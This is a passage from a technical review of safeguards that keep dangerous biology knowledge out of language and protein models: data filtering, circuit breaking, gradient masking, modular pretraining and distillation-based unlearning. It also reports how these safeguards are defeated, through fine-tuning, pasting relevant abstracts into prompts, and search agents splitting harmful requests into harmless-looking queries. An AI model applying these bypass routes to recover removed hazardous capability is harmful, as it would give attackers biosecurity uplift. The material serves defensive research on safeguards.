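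Small disadvantages could also add up over a long task. Suppose that a task requires a model to use $n$ passages correctly, that its chance of doing so is $p$ for each passage, and that its mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing the task is then

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If the unfiltered model handles 98% of passages correctly and the filtered model 95% (both figures are invented), their chances of handling 20 passages without an error are 67% and 36%. The three-point gap on a single passage grows to 31 points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a model can check one paper against another, but it shows why similar scores on an easy open-book test need not mean similar performance on a long project. Filtering might therefore be more useful against an attacker with a search tool than the test suggests, even though the model would still provide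 more uplift on a long project than on a single question.

Two papers from 2026 test models that can retrieve documents, though these models had ordinary safety training, not pretraining filtering. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares their answers to harmful requests when they are given different documents, and counts an answer as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flag it. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer, even though the documents could come from an ordinary source such as Wikipedia. Models behaved most safely when the documents were irrelevant, so the length of the prompt did not cause the unsafe answers.

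A model's safety without documents also did not reliably predict its safety with them. A Qwen model ranked third safest without documents and least safe with relevant ones. These models could already answer some harmful requests from memory, so the retrieved text may have made them less likely to refuse as well as more able to answer. A filtered model without refusal training would presumably not refuse anyway, so the retrieved text would mainly make it more able to answer.

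*COMPASS* (2026) examines search agents, models that send several queries and combine the results. It finds that retrieval raised the rate of harmful answers, and that an agent could split a harmful request into queries that each looked harmless but together produced a harmful answer. The average harmful rate was still 32.0% when the queries were screened and 33.8% when the retrieved documents were screened. The paper's own training method lowered it to 16.3%. A developer who hosts a filtered model and plans to block dangerous passages with an external classifier could face the same problem, because a classifier that judges each passage separately can miss harm that comes from combining them.

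A more direct test of the footnote would give people a task that requires dozens of papers in a harmless specialist subject. Some participants would have only a search tool, and others would have the same tool with either a filtered or an unfiltered model. Comparing the filtered-model group with the search-only group would show how much uplift remains after filtering, and comparing the two model groups would show how much uplift filtering prevents.

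O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in the open-book result for developers who keep their weights private. A developer could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that only trusted users can search. A vaccine researcher with access to the database would get a capable assistant, while anonymous users would get only the model trained without that knowledge.

This would control access to the developer's database but not to text that an anonymous user finds elsewhere and pastes into the prompt. Circuit breaking could block such text, but it would also stop the model from reading the database for the vaccine researcher. The developer would need to run two versions of the model. That may require fairly few extra resources, since O'Brien and colleagues implement circuit breaking by training a small set of added weights, which a developer could leave out for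 trusted users.

### Filtering and circuit breaking under each attack

Filtering and circuit breaking fail in different ways, so O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to both their strongly and weakly filtered models. They then repeated the attacks from their main experiment. The table shows what circuit breaking added to filtering.

| Attack | Effect of adding circuit breaking to a filtered model |
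|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Clear gain in resistance |
| Disturbed activations | Clear gain in resistance |
| Relevant abstract in the prompt | Clear gain in resistance |
| Fine-tuning on proxy papers | Slight gain at most |
| Fine-tuning combined with the relevant abstract | No effective resistance |

On their other evaluations, the combined models performed about as well as models with filtering alone.

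Circuit breaking's gains against solved examples and disturbed activations are real, but they may matter less than they seem to. Neither attack gives a filtered model the missing facts, and both seem to work mainly by making it better at guessing. Circuit breaking probably helps by disrupting the processing that this guessing relies on. Part of its effect here is therefore to prevent higher exam scores, which would not make the model much more useful to someone planning an attack. The open-book gain matters more in practice, because in that setting the prompt contains real information.

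The evidence for a gain under fine-tuning is weak. O'Brien and colleagues write that adding circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements" to tamper resistance. They go further in their list of released models, where they describe the strongly filtered model with circuit breaking and LAT as having state-of-the-art tamper resistance. Both statements can be true, since filtering alone already gave the best resistance in their tests and the combined model could be marginally better.

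A small gain is what one would expect, because circuit breaking fails so early. Suppose, pessimistically for the attacker, that fine-tuning must first undo circuit breaking and only then begins to teach the missing biology. The two delays would add up:

$$T_{\text{both}} \approx T_{\text{circuit breaking}} + T_{\text{filtering}}$$

In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, at a learning rate of 0.00003, a circuit-broken Llama model lasted 23 training steps and a filtered model lasted 126. Adding these gives 149 steps, 18% more than filtering alone. At lower learning rates, the filtered model lasted much longer and the circuit-broken one hardly at all, so the relative gain would be smaller. The figures come from different base models, and one training run can overcome both safeguards at once, so even this estimate is probably too high.

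As a rough rule, the combined model resists any single attack about as well as whichever safeguard works better against that attack. The combination is attractive to developers who host their own models, because filtering had little effect on general knowledge and ordinary users cannot remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning.

### Attacking both safeguards at once

O'Brien and colleagues present the combination as an example of defence in depth, also called the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The model works well for accidents but less well for attacks, because an attacker can look for a way through each safeguard in turn.

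The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the models and then giving them the open-book test, and every defence failed. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the facts that the filter had kept out of the training data.

An attacker who has the right passage doesn't need to put the missing knowledge back into the weights, so the attack could take much less training than the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the filtered models withstood. Undoing the circuit breaking may be enough, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly did that in the unfiltered model. If the same is true of the combined models, the attacker needs neither a large collection of dangerous papers nor a long training run. Recovering open-book use would then take about as much training as it does with circuit breaking alone, and filtering's tenfold advantage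 would not apply.

The filtering still has some value. An attacker who fine-tunes only on unrelated text gets a model much like the original filtered one, which can read a passage about virology but otherwise has little knowledge of the subject. The footnote about limited uplift applies here too, with the same weakness for tasks that involve many documents. An attacker who fine-tunes on the proxy papers gets a model with more knowledge but has to collect the papers first.

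An open-weight developer would therefore want a defence that stops the model from understanding text about the subject and also survives fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues call for post-training methods that do both. Such a defence may be harder to achieve than lasting knowledge removal. A filtered model must learn thousands of separate facts to catch up, whereas a model that garbles virology abstracts only needs to apply the reading ability it still uses on other text. That ability was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and any fine-tuning on ordinary text trains it further.

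### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by training the model on falsehoods. If a filtered model has no beliefs about a subject, an attacker's papers can fill the gap. A model with false beliefs might have to unlearn them first, which should slow fine-tuning. Earlier work by Anthropic's alignment team gave the idea some support, having changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents.

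The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP-Bio forget set in two ways. In the weakly corrupted version, the errors were meant to be hard for a non-expert to notice. In the strongly corrupted version, Claude changed the text radically and constantly referred to high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed each version into the last phase of pretraining for a strongly filtered model and attacked the resulting models.

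Neither version worked well. The models learned slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions during the fine-tuning attack, but in the other tests the false documents did not improve resistance and sometimes reduced it. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge, perhaps because the models became more familiar with biological language.

The researchers also suspect that the documents failed to give the models coherent false beliefs because Claude had rewritten each one separately, without a shared plan for which false claims to make. For example, three papers might correctly name the same protein as a virus's point of entry. If the rewritten versions name three different proteins, the model learns no consistent false belief, but it does learn that viruses enter cells through proteins and what such proteins are called. A better attempt might repeat a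 fixed set of false claims across many documents.

The tests were also poorly suited to detecting success. A false belief lowers a multiple-choice score only if it matches one of the wrong options; otherwise the model has to guess. With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model already scored at chance before any attack, so false beliefs could hardly lower its score further. Any benefit had to appear as slower learning during fine-tuning, where the gain was slight.

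The researchers tried a related method on the two small instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues. They had Claude rewrite harmful answers to comply with the request incompetently, then trained the models on the rewritten answers. Unlike circuit breaking, this was largely ineffective against attacks that elicit harmful answers. Even if the method worked for biology, it would have a serious drawback, because an honest student who asked about virology would also get false answers.

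## Knowledge localisation and distillation tested against filtering

Every filter misses some relevant documents and deletes some harmless ones, and making it stricter trades one error for the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the Deep Ignorance filter, whose word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, although only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. If these figures held for all 410 million pretraining documents, the search would have deleted about 19 million harmless documents and missed about 300,000 that contained proxy knowledge.

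Shilov and colleagues support the worry that missed documents matter more in larger models by citing research on data poisoning, in which attackers needed roughly the same number of planted documents to influence a model whatever its size. The worry is reasonable, although ordinary papers that a filter misses probably have less effect than documents designed to influence a model.

Researchers have tested two methods that depend less on complete labels. In knowledge localisation, the developer trains on all the text but steers the unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that can be deleted afterwards. In distillation, the developer applies ordinary unlearning to a finished model and then trains a new model to copy the unlearned model's outputs.

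### How selective gradient masking works

During training, the gradient indicates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking.

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every transformer block (the repeated unit of a language model). In Shilov and colleagues' largest model, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and 64 of 4,096 neurons in the layer that follows. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

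| Training text | While the model reads it | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to forget | The whole network runs | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The reserved weights are set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole network runs | All weights |

For text on the forbidden subject, the program computes the gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients for the ordinary weights to zero, so the reserved weights have to learn whatever the rest of the network can't already predict. Text confidently classified as being about something else trains the ordinary weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

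The method could improve on filtering in how it handles the unlabelled group. Suppose the subject is Spanish and the labels miss some Spanish stories. By the time the model trains on one of them, the reserved weights have already specialised in Spanish, so they should contribute most to the model's predictions and receive most of the update. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption. With filtering, a missed story stays in the training data and teaches Spanish to the whole model.

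Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring the size of the updates that unlabelled text would cause. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but both languages caused updates of similar size in the ordinary weights, so the support for absorption is weaker than one might expect. They suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size.

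### Removing Spanish with faulty labels

To control the labelling errors exactly, the researchers used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had Claude 3 Haiku translate all of it into Spanish. They moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. They trained 64-million-parameter models on 1.2 billion tokens in both languages and tried to remove their knowledge of Spanish. The filtered models trained on everything except the stories still labelled as Spanish.

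Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few percent of the Spanish text went undetected, while masking weakened slowly as the undetected share grew. With 1% undetected, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Its English was slightly worse than that of the model whose filter missed the same 1%, and about as good as that model's English had been four fifths of the way through training.

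Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the undetected text had taught the part of the model that remained:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{undetected Spanish tokens in training}}$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. When masking missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the final model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of them are tiny.

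This test favored masking in two ways. Spanish and English share few words, so the network can easily separate them, whereas virology and medicine share most of theirs. The researchers also chose the undetected stories at random, while a real classifier tends to miss the documents least like its labelled examples. Those are probably also the documents that the reserved weights are least likely to absorb.

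In a wider set of runs, masking removed more Spanish than filtering at every recall below 100%. Its advantage was largest at a recall of 40% to 80%, far below the 98% reported for Deep Ignorance. Masking also usually reduced English performance more than filtering did.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used the topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier and treated the articles labelled as biology (3.7% of the tokens) as the forget set. They added no labelling errors, but the labels were already incomplete because biology also appears in articles with other labels.

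The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to a few words, which would exaggerate how much it had forgotten. To avoid this, they fitted a small correction to every model's output before measuring its loss.

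They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means ordinary training on all the text would have reached the same loss with 5% less computation.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (should be high) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved much more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strict filter did. The paper puts the loss of general knowledge from masking at 5% in one place and 6% in others. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they were trained with the same amount of computation on fewer subjects.

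The choice between masking and the weak filter is less clear. Masking raised the penalty on biology by only four points, but raised it by 31 points on neighbouring subjects and 15 on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues instead emphasise that whenever the two models had the same loss on other subjects during training, the masked one was worse at biology. They found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare. The weak filter might still be the better choice for a developer who only wants to train and release one model. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the results could make filtering look practical here, but they warn that a frontier model might learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

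They then fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model had before the attack.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The attacker needed seven times as much text to undo masking as to undo RMU. The original model had seen about 137 million tokens of biology in the full training set. Undoing masking or strict filtering took two thirds of that amount, while undoing RMU took about a tenth.

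Masking outlasted the weak filter by only 25 steps, and part of that lead may have come from the masked model's worse general performance at the start. To check this, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. Masking then lasted about as long as the weak filter. The masked model also relearned biology faster at first, which suggests that masking had hidden some of it only superficially. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, but not clearly more so.

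These models were too small for a test such as WMDP-Bio, so the results measure only how well they predict encyclopedia text. Shilov and colleagues expect a masked model, like a filtered one, to use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt, but they did not test this.

### Removable modules in larger models

Maiwald and colleagues list as an advantage over filtering that masking can also produce two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. The developer could restrict the full model to trusted users. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, the full model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser version that let biology text update more of the network reduced this to 30%, and the penalty after deleting the reserved weights was still 88%.

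Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a method for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. During training on virology text, the virology module runs alongside the main network and always learns from the text, but the main network learns from it only sometimes. During training on ordinary text, they sometimes switch on a random module so that the main network learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each user.

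If all of the restricted text updates the main network, that network keeps much of the restricted knowledge after the developer switches the module off, but if none of it does, the modules have to relearn things the main network could have shared with them. In their tests on dual-use subjects, Roland and colleagues let half of the restricted text update the main network.

They report each model's performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In the first test, they removed story topics, such as alien encounters, from models with 26 million parameters. They compared their modules with filtering, adapters and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible. An adapter is a small set of weights that the developer adds to a filtered model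 and trains on one restricted subject.

| Method | Core topics | Restricted topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules performed almost identically to filtering. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on the topics they never saw, because children's stories on different topics use much of the same language. Fine-tuning on only 128 passages per topic almost completely reversed MaxEnt.

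Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800-million-parameter models and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Modules and adapters both came close to filtering, and fine-tuning again undid most of the unlearning. The success of adapters weakens the case for gradient routing, because adapters are simpler and start from an ordinary filtered model. Modules had an advantage when users needed several restricted subjects at once, since activating more than one adapter generally made the model worse.

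Modules also did much better than filtering and adapters when labels were incomplete. The researchers removed half the labels from the training data for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters treated all unlabelled text as permitted, and both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects. Modules trained on unlabelled text with the whole network active, and their ratio was 0.60. On permitted text, modules scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

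This is good evidence for absorption on realistic subjects, but the test used an unusually weak form of filtering. A developer with labels for half the data would normally train a classifier on that half and use it to label the rest. The unlabelled half was also random, so the test has the same limitation as the Spanish one.

The widest comparison covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with training data increased in proportion. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed about level on the rest. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more of the facts found only in the removed text. Modules and adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size.

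Larger models also regained less under fine-tuning, but part of this trend comes from the design of the attack, which always used about 500,000 tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the smallest unfiltered model's training tokens on each subject, and 0.2% of the largest model's. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as many tokens, and Roland and colleagues describe their own attacker as limited.

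The result at 5 billion parameters is less reliable than the others. The researchers changed how they combined gradients at that size without adjusting another setting to match, so the modules were better at virology, the subject they were meant to keep, than expected from the trend. They also trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above.

The claimed saving in computation depends on how many versions of a model the developer wants. Producing five versions, each with different subjects removed, takes five training runs with filtering and one with modules. A developer who wants only one model, without any of the restricted subjects, needs one run either way, and filtering is much simpler to implement. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and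 Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it starts with a trained base model, and the removable parts hold unwanted behaviors.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who has already trained an unfiltered model can't use any of these methods without starting again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a way to start from the finished model. They rely on distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. For each passage $x$, training minimises

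$$L = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\ \Vert\ p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability each model gives to every possible next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student has no access to the teacher's weights.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject must also lack knowledge of it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. They did the same with a randomly initialised model.

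All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the new model and the English-only model, which learned at about the same speed. A parallel experiment, which removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract, gave the same result. Training the bilingual model to imitate one that knew no Korean had changed its predictions but left much of its Korean in the weights. This helps explain why so many unlearning methods fail under fine-tuning, since most of them train a model to change its outputs.

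The new student started with no hidden knowledge of Korean and could learn only from the teacher's predictions, which contained almost no Korean. The same reasoning applies if the teacher is an unlearned model that retains knowledge of Korean in its weights but produces useless predictions on Korean text, because the student is trained on the predictions and doesn't inherit the weights.

To test this, Lee and colleagues applied Gradient Difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original models, then distilled each resulting teacher into a new student model. They attacked every model for up to 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the most successful attack at each point. Distillation always made relearning slower, and some students resisted almost as well as a model trained only on permitted data. Robustness also depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU student was less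 robust than the MaxEnt student. The RMU teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction right and 6.8% of multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

### What distillation costs

Training a new student takes about as much work as pretraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, creates the student by shrinking the unlearned model's weights and adding noise:

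$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to destroy. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on permitted material. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

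At the strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one trained only on permitted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train the latter. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving applies only to a developer who already has the unfiltered model, because these figures exclude the computation used to train it. Lee and colleagues also measured computation in training steps, but each distillation step runs the teacher as well as training the student. By the usual estimates, running a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation per step. If the steps are otherwise equal, that would raise the range to between 80% and 107%.

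The evidence on biology is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, after unlearning the WMDP material with MaxEnt or RMU. UNDO made both methods more resistant to relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by almost five points on average. Some other unlearning methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. They had no filtered version of Gemma for comparison, so the evidence that UNDO matches filtering comes only from the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

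### Whether distillation adds anything to filtering

An unlearned model may behave roughly as if it contained a classifier, producing noise when a passage looks forbidden and its normal predictions otherwise. This plausibly describes RMU in particular. If so, distilling the model is much like filtering the data with that hidden classifier. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same few labelled examples that UNDO uses, and filter the pretraining data with it.

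One reply is that a teacher's predictions carry more information than the text. Suppose a novelist wrote two books and the developer wants the model to forget one of them. A filter deletes every passage about that book but keeps a sentence that names the other. A teacher that knows both books will give some probability to the forbidden title at the point where the other title appears, so its student can learn the forbidden title from a harmless sentence. Making the teacher unlearn the book first might prevent this, although the teacher could still leak the title if it fails to recognise the sentence as related to that book. The example only shows that filtering the text is not enough when the student has a teacher that knows the forbidden book. It does not apply to a model pretrained directly on filtered text, which has no teacher.

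A better argument is that a developer can test and adjust an unlearned teacher many times before distilling it, whereas the effect of a filter becomes clear only after pretraining. But the tests would have to include the teacher's predictions on pretraining text, because a teacher can do badly on test questions about the subject and still predict useful details in other text.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with perfect filtering, so their results don't show how it compares with imperfect filtering. A direct test would use the same small set of labels to unlearn a teacher and to train a filter, then attack both the distilled model and the model trained on filtered data. Until someone runs that test, the strongest argument for the method is that it's practical for the many developers who already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They would only need to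 add the unlearning step beforehand.

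## Filtering in protein language models

Developers also filter the training data of models trained on biological sequences rather than English text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. Protein language models are trained on millions of these strings. Genomic language models are trained the same way on DNA, which is written with four letters.

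ESM-2 is one of the most widely used families of protein models. During training, a program hides some of the letters in each protein and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To test a trained model on a protein $x$ with $n$ letters, an experimenter hides each letter in turn and calculates

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid \text{all other letters of } x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter, so a lower loss is better. The same probabilities help predict what a mutation will do. If it replaces amino acid $a$ with $b$, its score is

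$$s = \log p(b) - \log p(a)$$

A low score means the replacement looks unusual for that position. Unusual replacements often damage the protein, because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes. These models speed up useful research, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that the models could also help someone design a new pathogen.

### Open weights and the choice of safeguard

Most biological models are small and come from universities, where researchers often build on each other's work. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models and counted 253 fine-tuned from earlier ones, including 58 based on ESM-2. This reuse requires access to the weights. Maiwald and colleagues call open release typical for specialised biological models, though only 23% of the surveyed models had open weights. Another 3.8% were available only through a hosted interface.

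*Protein Set Transformer* notes that the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks certain viral proteins. A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on such a block. Refusal training has no obvious equivalent in a model like ESM-2, which outputs probabilities instead of answers. Filtering is comparatively easy, because public databases label sequences by organism. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open and the genomic model Evo 2 removed viral sequences from their training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice".

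This is true of some prominent open models but not of the whole field. Epoch AI found safeguards in only 1.4% of models other than frontier language models. Of the biology-specific models with safeguards, 35% had filtered training data and 65% had safety methods applied after pretraining. These percentages imply about 17 models, six of them with filtered data.

### Training without viral proteins

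Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. They used five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did.

| Proteins removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| From viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From viruses that infect any organism with cell nuclei | 130,503 | 0.26% |
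| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, one per amino acid. To save money, they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and at 3 billion parameters they used only the two widest filters.

The next table compares models trained without viral proteins to unfiltered models of the same size. The last column shows the change in the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance.

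| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model does. The widest filter raised the loss at 3 billion parameters by about 0.26, so the models had evidently learned something about viral proteins from similar proteins in other organisms. The changes in correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. In a third test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein's chain touch each other when it folds. Filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points at the three largest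 model sizes.

Performance on other proteins hardly changed. Filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 at any model size, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, as Roland and colleagues also found for language models. Filtered models improved with size, but unfiltered models improved more. Between the smallest size and the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On viral proteins, the filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from size as the unfiltered ones (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The largest filtered model still did better on viral mutations than the smallest unfiltered one.

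Longer training would probably have increased the effect. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when the researchers stopped at 150,000 steps, and the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000.

The increase in loss varied widely between viruses. Among the viral families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78% of the increase in the largest model. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, and it was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. For a group of pathogens on official biosecurity control lists, the loss at 650 million parameters rose by 0.070, little more than half the average increase. A developer who relied on the average could therefore badly overestimate the protection against a particular pathogen.

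### The cost of restoring performance

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of the amount used in pretraining. They checked performance every 500 steps for most models, so they report the compute needed for recovery as a range. The table gives this compute in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) for models trained with the widest filter.

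| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting viral mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Below 0.04 | Below 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Below 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Average performance on both measures returned to the unfiltered level at every size. The most expensive case requires 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, which takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, and costs about $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The models with the widest filter recovered without training on the roughly 1.9 million similar proteins that the filter had also removed.

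Larger models needed more tokens than smaller ones, although the researchers had expected them to need fewer. They learned faster per step but had more to relearn. Each token also took more computation.

Even the highest figure may overstate the protection, because it comes from a group that includes viruses infecting bacteria. For the main group of human-infecting viruses, where filtering had its largest effect, performance recovered within the first 500 steps at every model size. The researchers tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, and they acknowledge that attacks requiring fewer resources may exist.

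Recovery was less complete on some individual tests. After 5,000 steps, the correlation with laboratory measurements was still more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model's on up to two of 45 sets of measurements, and the largest shortfall was 0.136.

The attack also made the models slightly worse at other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 by the time viral performance recovered. This is more than the effect of filtering itself, but it would hardly deter an attacker interested only in viruses. The fine-tuning data contained only viral proteins, so mixing in others might reduce the damage.

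The researchers tested whether the restored model was as useful as an unfiltered one by training both further on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins held out from this training, the two scored within 0.001 of each other, while a filtered model given the same training remained 0.063 behind.

Training the filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone raised its correlation for viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning how to rank mutations in general, rather than from recovering hidden knowledge, which benign fine-tuning did bring back in the circuit-broken language models.

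Maiwald and colleagues did not test unlearning or an external classifier, so their experiment shows how durable filtering is in these models but not which safeguard is best. An unlearned protein model might regain the removed capability even more easily than a filtered one, in which case filtering would still be the better choice.

### Earlier tests on Evo 2

Black and colleagues had already tried to undo the filtering in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and a control copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. Since DNA has four letters, random guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

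Median perplexity on 12 human-infecting viruses left out of the fine-tuning was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human-infecting viruses. The difference between the control and that copy was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the models predicted a property of mutations in a virus that none of them had seen. The copy trained on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59 and a specialised tool scored 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

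Fine-tuning helped somewhat, but the study had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it can't show whether 3.55 represents most of what filtering had removed or only a small part of it. Limited computing power also forced the researchers to cut the length of DNA the model could read from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model before the attack began.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) used an unfiltered ESM-2 model as a rough substitute for the missing baseline, an unfiltered Evo 2. About 29 hours of fine-tuning on an H100 raised Evo 2's average correlation for viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM-2's level. But ESM-2 reads proteins instead of DNA and had different training data, so its score doesn't show what an unfiltered Evo 2 would have achieved.

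### Why proteins may differ from text

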